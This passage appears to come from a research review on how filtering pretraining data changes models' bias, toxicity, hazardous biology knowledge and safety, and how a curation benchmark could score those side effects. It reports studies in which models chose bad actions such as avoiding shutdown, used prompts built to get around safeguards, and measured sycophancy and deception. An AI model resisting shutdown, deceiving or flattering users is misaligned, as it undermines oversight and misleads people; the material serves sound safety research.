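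Many of the 131 models share a dataset, a developer and a training recipe, so they provide far fewer than 131 independent pieces of evidence about data. The regression allowed for differences between tests but not for each model contributing 26 results. Its estimates are therefore probably less certain than they appear.

Comparisons across released models can be misleading. Sarridis and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better on CelebA across their full set, with a rank correlation of 0.48. But when they compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones did slightly worse, by 0.56 points on average.

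Better models may also learn every association more clearly, whether it is accurate, harmless or prejudiced. The strong results for flowers and weapons fit this explanation. So does the finding in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) that CLIP models trained on more data judge faces in ways that more closely resemble human biases. If this is the main cause, any method that improves a model would raise its bias scores, not just filtering.

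The released models trained on CommonPool and DataComp at the same scale share a pool and a recipe, so comparing them would be an easy first step. A full test would require training new models with the same architecture on a random subset of one pool, on a filter's selection of the same size, and on a third selection with the filter's cut-off adjusted to give every group the same pass rate. Researchers would repeat each run several times and save the models at regular intervals to compare bias at equal accuracy as well as after equal training.

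If the random and filtered models had the same bias at equal accuracy, the filter would probably be raising bias only by making the model more accurate. If the filtered model was still more biased, the extra bias would come from which pairs the filter kept. The third selection would then show whether it came from unequal pass rates or from a change in how the remaining images portray each group.

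## Experiments on filters meant to make models safer

Some researchers have tried to make models safer by removing or rewriting unsafe images, text about dangerous biology, or stories about misbehaving AI in the training data. Most also trained the models further, as developers do before a release, and tested them again.

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation often follows, using pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the better one.

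### Unsafe images in the training data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million images made by other image generators. The LlavaGuard classifier rated 96,000 of them (1.2%) unsafe, in categories such as violence, nudity and self-harm. The team removed these unsafe images from one version of the dataset and repeated them in two others to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%.

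Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained for 100,000 steps. The researchers gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe pictures, and had LlavaGuard rate the resulting pictures. The table shows the percentage rated unsafe before and after the fine-tuning described below.

| Unsafe share of training images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
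| 0 | 16.6 | 25.3 |
| 1.2 | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 29.9 |
| 9.6 | 26.4 | 32.2 |

Small amounts of unsafe data had a large effect, and further amounts added little. Going from 0% to 1.2% raised the rate by 4.0 points, while going from 5% to 9.6% raised it by 0.9. Friedrich and colleagues fitted the curve

q(p) = q₀ + Δ · pⁿ / (cⁿ + pⁿ),

where p is the unsafe share of the training images, q₀ is the rate at 0%, Δ is the largest possible increase, c is the share that produces half of that increase, and n sets the steepness. The fitted value of c was 1.2%, the same as the share in the original dataset. A filter therefore has to catch most of the unsafe images to have much effect. In an extra run with about half of them removed, the rate fell by 1.6 points, compared with 4.4 points when all were removed (both measured on 4,000 of the prompts).

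The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the researchers put all 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million, the rate was 26.2%, close to the rate for the much larger dataset with the same 9.6% share.

On harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time, so a benchmark that used only ordinary prompts would have found no difference between them. Filtering did not measurably change standard scores for image quality or for how well pictures match their prompts. Those scores don't measure who appears in the pictures, which filtering can also change, as OpenAI's safety filter did.

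Short training runs would also have hidden the effect, because the gap of about four points appeared only after 25,000 steps. At that point, the models trained on 0% and 1.2% unsafe images still had almost identical rates (33.5% and 33.7%), and a repeat with a different random seed gave the same result.

LlavaGuard both filtered the data and graded the output, which raises the same circularity concern as Perspective did for text. Three other classifiers ranked the 0%, 1.2% and 5% models in the same order, although they disagreed about the absolute rates.

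### Unsafe output without unsafe training images

The model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for one prompt in six, possibly because LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by removing every image that any of the four classifiers flagged. This excluded another 14.7% of the data but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. They also trained a model on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard had rated safe, and it produced unsafe pictures for 23.1% of prompts.

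The researchers think the model can combine things it learned from harmless pictures into an unsafe one. The text encoder also contributes. Replacing it with ordinary CLIP lowered the rate from 16.6% to 14.7%, and using SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe concepts, lowered it to 9.6%.

Filtering worked best for visually distinctive content. The amount of nudity and sexual content in the output closely tracked the share of unsafe training data, but the amount of hate and self-harm content had no clear relationship to it.

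### Fine-tuning on safe images

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 3,350 attractive images, all of which the four classifiers rated safe. Unsafe output rose in every model, by 8.7 points for the 0% model and 5.8 points for the 9.6% model. The gap between those two models narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

The comparison between 0% and 1.2% is more relevant to a curator, because it shows the effect of filtering the original dataset. After fine-tuning on data that contained nothing unsafe, that gap shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3, which is barely larger than the chance variation expected with 10,000 prompts. Most of the benefit of filtering was therefore lost.

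The fine-tuning was unusually heavy, with 20,000 steps on very few images, but a repeat with only 1,000 steps raised the 0% model's rate by the same 8.7 points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, which would make unsafe content easier to produce and to detect. They did not try training meant to make the models safer.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

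In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used filters to try to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens from the DataComp-LM organisers' dataset, then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised text.

The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the second stage and removed 5.0% of them. The researchers kept the total amount of training the same.

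One study measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on related but less hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, so the study dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

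O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. However, their general knowledge test left out four biology subjects, and their separate test of harmless biology covered only high-school and college biology. Neither test included virology or medical genomics, which overlap with the removed material and are probably where a medical student would notice the filter most.

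Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, although it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added after pretraining. The filtered models were also more resistant than models with only post-training safeguards when the researchers deliberately trained both on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text.

Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information in a document supplied to them, such as a search result. The effect of filtering survived further fine-tuning, but whether it survives full post-training is untested, because none of the models had been turned into an assistant.

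How well filtering works may depend on the kind of knowledge removed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from several studies that filtering gives lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a narrow topic. They also cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. Such results are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

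### Toxic data that makes toxicity easier to remove

Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters reduce a model's toxic output but also make it worse at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues used their models trained with varying amounts of 4chan text to test whether better recognition helps developers remove toxicity later.

The table compares the model trained only on C4 with one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. It gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, based on Perspective, for two sets of prompts.

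| Later treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
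| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The base model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but after every treatment it was the less toxic of the two. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after preference optimisation. With either method, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% or 15% of the data, and it rose again at 20%.

Steering doesn't involve further training. It shifts some of the model's internal values as it writes, away from a direction associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues explain its success with a measure they call entanglement. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 inside the model, its entanglement is

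Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

When entanglement is high, suppressing one concept also disturbs another. In a tiny artificial model, giving a rare concept more training data lowered its entanglement. The researchers did not measure entanglement directly in the language models, but simple classifiers that read the models' internal values were, on average, about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity in a model trained with 4chan text than in one trained without it.

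The last row of the table looks better than it is, because strong steering also raised the loss on ordinary text from about 2.6 for both models to 3.23 for the 4chan model and 2.88 for the other. Weak steering is a fairer comparison, because the losses stayed almost equal (2.65 and 2.63) and the 4chan model was still less toxic.

With strong steering, the 4chan model also gave fewer harmful answers to 200 requests designed to get around its safeguards (38.5% against 46%), but a difference that size could be due to chance. The evidence for keeping toxic data is therefore mainly the toxicity scores of one-billion-parameter models.

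### Rewriting harmful pages instead of removing them

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared removing harmful pages with rewriting them. They used classifiers to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5, then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. A language model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 and explained what was harmful about their content. It turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request, then turned those conversations into articles about the ethics involved.

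After pretraining, the models learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with (%) |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8 |
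| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6 |
| With refusals also added | 25.1 |
| With articles on ethics also added | 20.0 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, and each addition made it safer. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that never sees harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but they didn't train a model with the same number of pages removed at random, so some of the five-point increase could come from less varied data.

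The complete method also tags harmful passages during pretraining. When the model generates text, a search procedure drops continuations likely to lead to a tag. This lowered the final rate to 8.4%.

A test run immediately after safety training would have shown almost no benefit from safety pretraining. Before any post-training, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. After safety training, both models had similarly low rates. Fine-tuning on mathematics then nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate but barely changed the safety-pretrained model's.

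The researchers report no loss on standard capability tests. They are less consistent about helpfulness. In their introduction, they mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals, but they found no increase in a test of 300 harmless requests.

### When to introduce safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same model size and rewritten data. Their models started on safe pages only. The researchers added the rewritten pages and refusals from the beginning, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or never.

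With ordinary text generation, the base models that started receiving this data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the one that never received it was the least safe. After the mathematics fine-tuning, starting at 20% worked best. With the search procedure that avoids tags, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. The best schedule therefore depends on when researchers test the model and how it generates text.

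Average scores on seven capability tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, but scores on one of them, the factual knowledge test TriviaQA, differed much more. The model trained with rewritten data from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages.

Starting earlier also means using more safety data in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of safety data, which suggests that timing matters too. But a later start could help while the smaller amount of data hurts, and the two effects would partly cancel. Giving every model the same total amount of safety data would separate them.

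### Text about AI and a model's own behaviour

Web text about AI includes a lot of fiction and research about systems that deceive people or seek power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. The unfiltered baseline was a model from O'Brien and colleagues with a different final stage of training.

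A word-based filter removed documents about AI, about 9% of the total, from one model's training data. The researchers trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and behaved well in similar situations in the other's.

The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

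| Pretraining data | Questions matched by synthetic documents (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The second column of results is better evidence than the first, because the researchers wrote the synthetic documents around the first column's questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is closer to no clear preference than to a strong tendency to misbehave. The filtered model also scored worse than the unfiltered one on a questionnaire about traits such as manipulativeness, possibly because it had learned little about how an AI assistant behaves.

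All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra bad examples had done worse than the unfiltered one before this post-training, but now did better, with or without that instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

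Filtering lowered the average score on seven capability tests by one point, and adding good examples lowered it by two to four. The loss was concentrated in a few tests. When the researchers added good examples throughout pretraining, scores on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense each fell by 11 points. Adding them only in the last tenth of base training kept most of the safety benefit and lowered the average score by two points.

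Each version was trained only once, and a choice between two written answers is weak evidence of how an AI agent would act. The post-training also focused on misuse and toxicity, so training aimed at deception or power-seeking might have closed more of the gap.

### Whether the results conflict

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether to remove harmful data. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the answer depends on whether the aim is to remove knowledge or a tendency. A technical fact appears in few documents, and a model can't easily work it out from other text. Being rude or complying with a bad request takes no special knowledge, so a model can do either without having seen many examples, and examples may help it learn what to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models released by Maini and colleagues and found that filtered versions did not consistently keep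 their safety training better than unfiltered ones.

The image results only partly fit this idea. Filtering worked best on nudity and sexual content, where a model needs to know what something looks like. But fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the benefit in image models, whereas it didn't restore the missing biology knowledge in language models. An image model may be able to piece together an unsafe picture from safe ones more easily than a language model can reconstruct a missing fact.

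The later training also differed. A model's ability to recognize toxic text is useful when a developer then trains or steers the model away from it. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their generator only to make better-looking pictures, so it could not benefit in this way. Safety training might narrow the gap between their models further or even reverse it.

Another apparent conflict comes from what the studies compared. Li and colleagues found that their cleanest data gave the least toxic base model. Sam and colleagues found that safe pages alone gave the least safe base model, but they compared those pages with data that included refusals and explanations of harm, not with raw harmful text. They also measured whether the model completed harmful prompts, not whether its language was toxic.

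The results are therefore compatible, although the distinction between knowledge and tendencies is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it directly by removing dangerous facts from one copy of a dataset and toxic text from another, training a model on each copy, and then putting both models through the same post-training.

### How later training changes a filter's effect

The next table shows how much safer the first dataset in each comparison made the model, before and after later training. The figures are differences in percentage points, or in points on the toxicity scale for the 4chan comparisons. A negative number means the first dataset gave the safer model.

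| Study | Comparison | Base model | After later training | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues | 0% against 1.2% unsafe images | −4.0 | −1.3 | Attractive, safe images |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 0% against 9.6% unsafe images | −9.8 | −6.9 | Attractive, safe images |
| Li and colleagues | No 4chan text against 10% (RealToxicityPrompts) | −14.9 | +2.2 | Supervised fine-tuning |
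| Li and colleagues | No 4chan text against 10% (RealToxicityPrompts) | −14.9 | +16.7 | Preference optimisation |
| Maini and colleagues | Complete safety method against standard data | −33 | −30 | Safety training, then mathematics |
| Tice and colleagues | Good AI examples against unfiltered data | −36 | −25 | Fine-tuning and preference optimisation |

The rows aren't comparable because the tests and the types of later training differ. But the base model's result does not reliably predict the size of the final effect, and for 4chan text it predicts the wrong direction.

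DataComp-LM tests only base models. If it added a test of toxic generation, C4 alone would rank above the mixture of C4 and 4chan text, even though the mixture gave the less toxic model after preference optimisation. To predict the safety of finished models, a benchmark would need to put every entry through the same later training. The result would still depend on when the models were tested, because the large benefit of safety pretraining was hard to see until the models had also been fine-tuned on mathematics.

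## What an alignment-relevant curation benchmark would measure

Nobody has published a complete design for a curation benchmark that covers safety, fairness and diversity as well as capability. Several papers propose parts of one, and the rest has to be inferred from the results and gaps of experiments on filters. Such a benchmark would keep the fixed training recipe of DataComp and DataComp-LM, report several outcomes for each dataset, and repeat some of the tests after post-training.

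### A benchmark that reports separate scores

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the starting model and the fine-tuning method, and has AI agents collect training data over five rounds to try to improve the model in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science at once. After each round, an agent receives a score for each domain and a list of the models that no other model beats. The final scores come from test questions the agent never sees.

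Separate scores show losses that an average hides. Training Ministral-3-3B on the best agent's data raised its average score by 5.3 points, with large gains in medicine and code, but lowered its mathematics score by 4.3 points. Wang and colleagues tried three agents on three starting models, and in all nine combinations the final model was worse at mathematics than the starting model.

All five domains measure only capability, so a dataset that made a model more toxic would not score lower for it. The same format could include safety and fairness outcomes, but no one has tried this.

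### The outcomes

The table lists outcomes that seem worth measuring alongside capability, given the evidence on filters. Most of the measures come from published studies, but the set as a whole is an inference and hasn't been tested.

| Outcome | Measure | Stage | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Pass rate for each group | Data | Wrong group labels, and spam counted as a group's text |
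| Dialect | Loss on pairs of texts with the same content in two dialects | Base model | A small gap in loss can hide a large change in what the model writes |
| Performance across groups | Worst-group accuracy | Base model and after post-training | Too few test items per group |
| Toxicity | Toxic generation and toxicity identification, reported separately | Base model and after post-training | Classifier mistakes, and too few prompts to catch rare outputs |
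| Hazardous knowledge | Accuracy on technical questions, without answer options to choose from | Base model, and after fine-tuning on the removed subject | Test questions that are easier or less specific than the real danger |
| Conduct | How often the model deceives or flatters users in set situations | After post-training | A written choice may not match what an AI agent would do |

The dialect measure could include the model's replies as well as its loss. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives models the same prompts in African American English and standard American English, then compares the toxicity of the replies. As with Xu and colleagues' paired tweets, a difference can't be due to the subject, but it could arise because the toxicity classifier misjudges replies written in African American English.

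Worst-group accuracy is biased downwards when the groups are small, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below that group's true accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of six regions, and the test has 400 images per region. Each region's score then has a standard error of two points, and the lowest of the six will average about 77.5%. This bias matters less if the benchmark uses the same test for every entry, but it still makes an entry with equal accuracy in every group look unequal.

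Measuring toxic generation takes a large number of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast rare bad outputs on larger sets drawn from 85,601 toxic prompts. It measured risk as a model's probability of starting its reply with a blocked token. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some sizes of the larger set. At each model's worst size, it was too low by a factor of 8 to 46 for the six Qwen3 models and by a factor of 246 for the largest Gemma 3 model. A dataset could therefore look safe on a short test even if a model trained on it would produce many bad outputs once millions of people used it.

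For hazardous knowledge, the benchmark would also need to test models that can look things up, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information in a document they were given. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web more effectively than novices and the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still give some protection when a model can search, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

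Conduct is the least developed outcome. The experiment by Tice and colleagues tested choices such as whether to accept a shutdown, but the filter studies offer little on sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A simple measure would ask each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user suggesting a wrong answer:

sycophancy = P(wrong answer | wrong suggestion) − P(wrong answer | no suggestion).

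Subtracting the second term avoids mistaking a model's limited knowledge for sycophancy. Base models are not trained to answer users, so this test makes sense only after post-training.

### Separating the filter from the loss of data

A filter changes which documents a model sees, and it may also leave so few that the model has to repeat them. To separate the two effects, the organisers could train a third model on a random sample of the pool, with the same size as the filtered dataset. If y is any outcome, then

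y(filtered) − y(pool) = [y(filtered) − y(random)] + [y(random) − y(pool)].

The first bracket is the effect of which data the filter selected, and the second is the effect of having less data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* used a similar control.

The organisers would then give each finished model the same post-training, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, such as the fine-tuning on mathematics that revealed the benefit of Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining. They would test the model after each step. A single post-training recipe might suit one dataset better than another, as a single learning rate can in pretraining. Using two quite different recipes would show how much the ranking depends on that choice.

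### Finding unsafe examples without discarding refusals

Text that responds well to something harmful, such as a refusal, is one group that needs its own pass rate. Maini and colleagues found that adding such text made models safer, but a crude filter would remove it because it discusses the same subjects as the harmful text.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example influenced a model's outputs. In its toxicity task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are mixed into about 10,000 ordinary conversations, and a method has to find them. A harder version also includes conversations in which a toxic prompt gets a safe reply. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one and about 0.01 if the ranking is random.

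The table compares Rep-Sim and LESS, two methods that use the model being trained, against two ready-made safety classifiers. Rep-Sim, a simple baseline, compares the model's internal representations of the examples. LESS compares how each example would change the model in training.

| Method | Model used | Without safe replies | With safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep-Sim | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.672 | 0.498 |
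| Rep-Sim | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Rep-Sim | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Pythia, 1 billion | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| LESS | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Its own | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard | Its own | 0.827 | 0.817 |

With the largest model, Rep-Sim was almost perfect until Jiao and colleagues added the safe replies. Rep-Sim and LESS then flagged many of those replies as unsafe, probably because they resemble unsafe conversations in style and subject. The two classifiers' results hardly changed. A curation benchmark that measured only how much unsafe text a filter caught could therefore favour a filter that also discards safe refusals.

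Attribution may still help explain a side effect after a benchmark has found it. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most harmful and retrained the model, its safety improved. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should turn such findings into general rules about data and test those rules on new datasets. It proposes comparing each rule with selection methods that need less compute, using the same total compute for both and counting the compute used to discover the rule.

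That condition matters because attribution can require a lot of computation. In DATE-LM's pretraining task, a gradient-based method used 11 times as much computation as random selection and gave an average score of 50.3%, while a classifier for educational text used 1.07 times as much and gave 50.6%.

### Three ways to combine the outcomes

A weighted average multiplies each outcome by a weight and adds the results. It always gives a ranking, but someone has to decide how much toxicity is worth a point of accuracy, and a small weight can easily hide a large loss, as it does in DataComp's average. The result also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or relative terms. In ParetoRSI-Gym, the agent CheetahClaw made models 0.3 points worse on average, but 2.9% better when Wang and colleagues averaged the relative changes. Averaging relative changes gives more weight to tests on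 which the starting model scored poorly.

A capability ranking with limits first removes every entry that fails a minimum standard, then ranks the rest by capability. A high capability score therefore can't make up for failing on safety. However, contestants gain nothing by exceeding the minimum, and an entry that barely fails is removed just like one that fails badly.

A Pareto front needs no weights or limits. Entry A beats entry B if A is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. The front is the set of entries that no other entry beats, but it rules out very few when there are many outcomes. If ten entries had unrelated scores, an average of about three would be on the front with two outcomes, and about nine with six.

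### The same models under different rules

The models that Longpre and colleagues trained on C4 show how much the choice of rule matters. The seven candidates are unfiltered data, the inverse toxicity filter, and toxicity filters at five thresholds. The next table gives the winner under different rules, with percent changes from the model trained on unfiltered data.

| Rule | Winner | Question answering | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
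|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best question answering | Inverse filter | +1.7 | +15.6 | +1.4 |
| Best question answering, with toxic generation no higher than without a filter | Threshold 0.95 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| The same, but with toxic generation at least 5% lower | Threshold 0.9 | −0.7 | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Best question answering, with neither toxicity measure worse than without a filter | No filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
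| Equal weight for all three changes | Threshold 0.3 | −2.7 | −52.1 | −5.2 |
| Pareto front | All seven | | | |

If models are ranked by question answering alone, the most toxic one wins. Adding a limit on toxic generation makes the model filtered at the 0.95 threshold the winner, and adding a second limit, on identification, leaves only the unfiltered model eligible. Limits set relative to the unfiltered model can thus rule out every filter, even one that halves toxic generation, because of a slight loss elsewhere. The organisers would have to decide how large a loss to accept, and should do so before they see the entries.

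All seven models are on the Pareto front. Stricter thresholds always gave less toxic generation but worse identification, so no model beats another on all three outcomes. If identification were left out, the 0.95 threshold would beat unfiltered data, with the same toxic generation and slightly better question answering. Adding the five models with quality filters brings the total to twelve, and only the one with the inverse quality filter is not on the front, because it was worse than no filter on every outcome.

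The weighted average has a less obvious fault. Suppose the score counts only question answering and toxic generation:

S = Q − wT,

where Q and T are the percent changes and w is the weight on toxicity. The inverse filter scores 1.7 − 15.6w, and the 0.3 threshold scores −2.7 + 52.1w. These are equal when w is 0.065. Below that value the inverse filter wins, and above it the 0.3 threshold wins. The other five never win at any weight, because a mix of the two extremes would always score higher than they do. A small change in w can therefore move the prize from the most toxic model to the least toxic one, and a weighted average could never choose a moderate filter here, even if most people would prefer one.

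Chance could also decide some of these results. The 0.95 threshold is exactly at the limit for toxic generation, and Longpre and colleagues' two measurements of unfiltered C4 differed by about 4.5%, so that threshold could easily have failed on another run.

This problem gets worse as the number of entries grows. Suppose repeated measurements of toxic generation have a standard deviation of 3%, and 20 contestants submit datasets that each truly raise it by 5%. Each dataset has about a 5% chance of appearing to meet the limit, so there is a 62% chance that at least one will. The organisers should therefore retrain the leading entries with new random seeds before declaring a winner.

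The stage at which a benchmark tests models matters as much as the rule it applies. A toxicity limit applied to Li and colleagues' base models would have excluded the 4chan mixtures that produced the least toxic models after post-training. Ranking by capability would not have identified those mixtures either, because accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed with the share of 4chan text (31.2% with none and 32.8% at a share of 20%).

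The best compromise is probably to rank datasets by capability, subject to a few limits applied after post-training, and to publish a table of every outcome. The limits would cover harms that most people agree are unacceptable, such as a large rise in hazardous knowledge. For the other outcomes, readers could use the Pareto front to discard clearly worse datasets and then apply their own priorities. Someone building a moderation tool might choose the inverse toxicity filter, which would be a poor choice for a children's tutor.

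### Whether small runs predict side effects

Organisers usually rely on small models because large ones cost too much. This works fairly well for capability. Filter rankings at DataComp's different scales had rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, but there were important exceptions. The best filter at the largest scale scored only 0.144 at the smallest, well behind plain CLIP filtering at 0.173.

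Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, provide the most thorough test for language models. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets, including versions of C4, Dolma and the DataComp-LM organisers' dataset. Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of dataset pairs that a small run puts in the right order:

decision accuracy = share of pairs (A, B) where sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B).

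Here ŷ is the small model's score and y is the average score of three models with a billion parameters each. Scores from models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the pairs in the correct order, which leaves about 60 of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 datasets in the wrong order. Eight methods that extrapolate from several small model sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

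All of the tests in DataDecide measure knowledge and reasoning. Some were much easier to predict than others, and Magnusson and colleagues trace the difference to two things: how much scores vary between repeated runs, and how far apart the datasets are. If two datasets truly differ by δ and repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, the chance that one run of each gives the right order is

Φ(δ / (σ√2)),

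where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For some datasets, σ was as high as two points even at a billion parameters. A true difference of two points would then come out right about 76% of the time with one run of each dataset, and 89% with the average of three. A difference of 0.2 points would come out right only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The advantage of the 0.95 threshold over unfiltered C4 was no bigger than that.

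Rare outputs and small groups make σ larger, so many side effects will be harder to predict than general accuracy. DataDecide found that the probability a small model gives to the correct answer often predicts large-model results better than the small model's accuracy does. On two coding tests, using this probability raised decision accuracy from a nearly useless level to about 80%. To make side effects easier to predict, a safety test for small models could similarly measure the probability of a harmful reply instead of counting harmful replies, but this measure would first need checking against larger models.

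There is little direct evidence on side effects, and some of it is discouraging because it suggests that results from small models can mislead. The harm from outdated pretraining data almost vanished in Longpre and colleagues' smallest models. On news summaries, the large models lost 0.73 points for each year the data was out of date, while the small ones gained 0.31. The change in "criminal" labels between LAION-400M and LAION-2B also reversed with model size, though training length may have contributed. Short runs can mislead too, as the Dollar Street results for CLIP filtering showed.

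*IF-GUIDE* (2025) offers some more encouraging evidence about choosing data with small models. It uses data attribution to find toxic tokens before retraining. A model with 160 million parameters chose tokens about as well as one with a billion. Changing the model that chose the tokens altered two toxicity measures, both on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.045. This shows that a small model can find toxic text for a larger one, but it doesn't show that the small model's own toxicity predicts the larger model's.

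The results from DATE-LM are less encouraging even for data selection. When the data contained no safe replies, Rep-Sim was much better at finding unsafe examples with an eight-billion-parameter model than with a one-billion-parameter model, but it was no better when the data did contain them. LESS did worse with the larger model in both cases. Model size may not fully explain these differences, because the comparison covers only three models from different families.

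*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes the general point that researchers have to train some large models to check whether small runs predict large ones, because more small runs can't establish this. It also cites evidence that small runs stop being a reliable guide to data selection when other training settings change.

A benchmark could do this check with a handful of its entries. Training models on six datasets at both sizes would give 15 pairs of datasets to compare, and the organisers could calculate decision accuracy separately for each side effect. Fifteen pairs are enough to show when small runs are useless for predicting a side effect, but not to distinguish 75% accuracy from 85%. A cheaper start would be to run toxicity and dialect tests on the DataDecide models, which are all public and need no further pretraining.

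### Objections

Post-training may override the effects of pretraining, which is one objection to measuring them. In the experiments on safety filters, later training removed most of the benefit of filtering out unsafe images, but not the benefit of adding examples of good AI behaviour. Testing models before and after post-training would show which effects last. If a filter's effect always disappeared, curators could drop the filter and keep the data.

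Group labels and toxicity labels are both contested. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) describes a dataset in which 17,280 people rated social media comments. Their perceptions of toxicity varied with their demographics, beliefs and experiences. Averaging the ratings would hide this disagreement. The organisers could publish results by group of raters and treat a ranking as settled only if it holds for every group. For fairness tests, they could choose measures that don't require guessing anyone's identity, such as recorded household income or pairs of texts in two dialects. Those measures cover fewer groups, so audits based on imperfect labels would still be needed.

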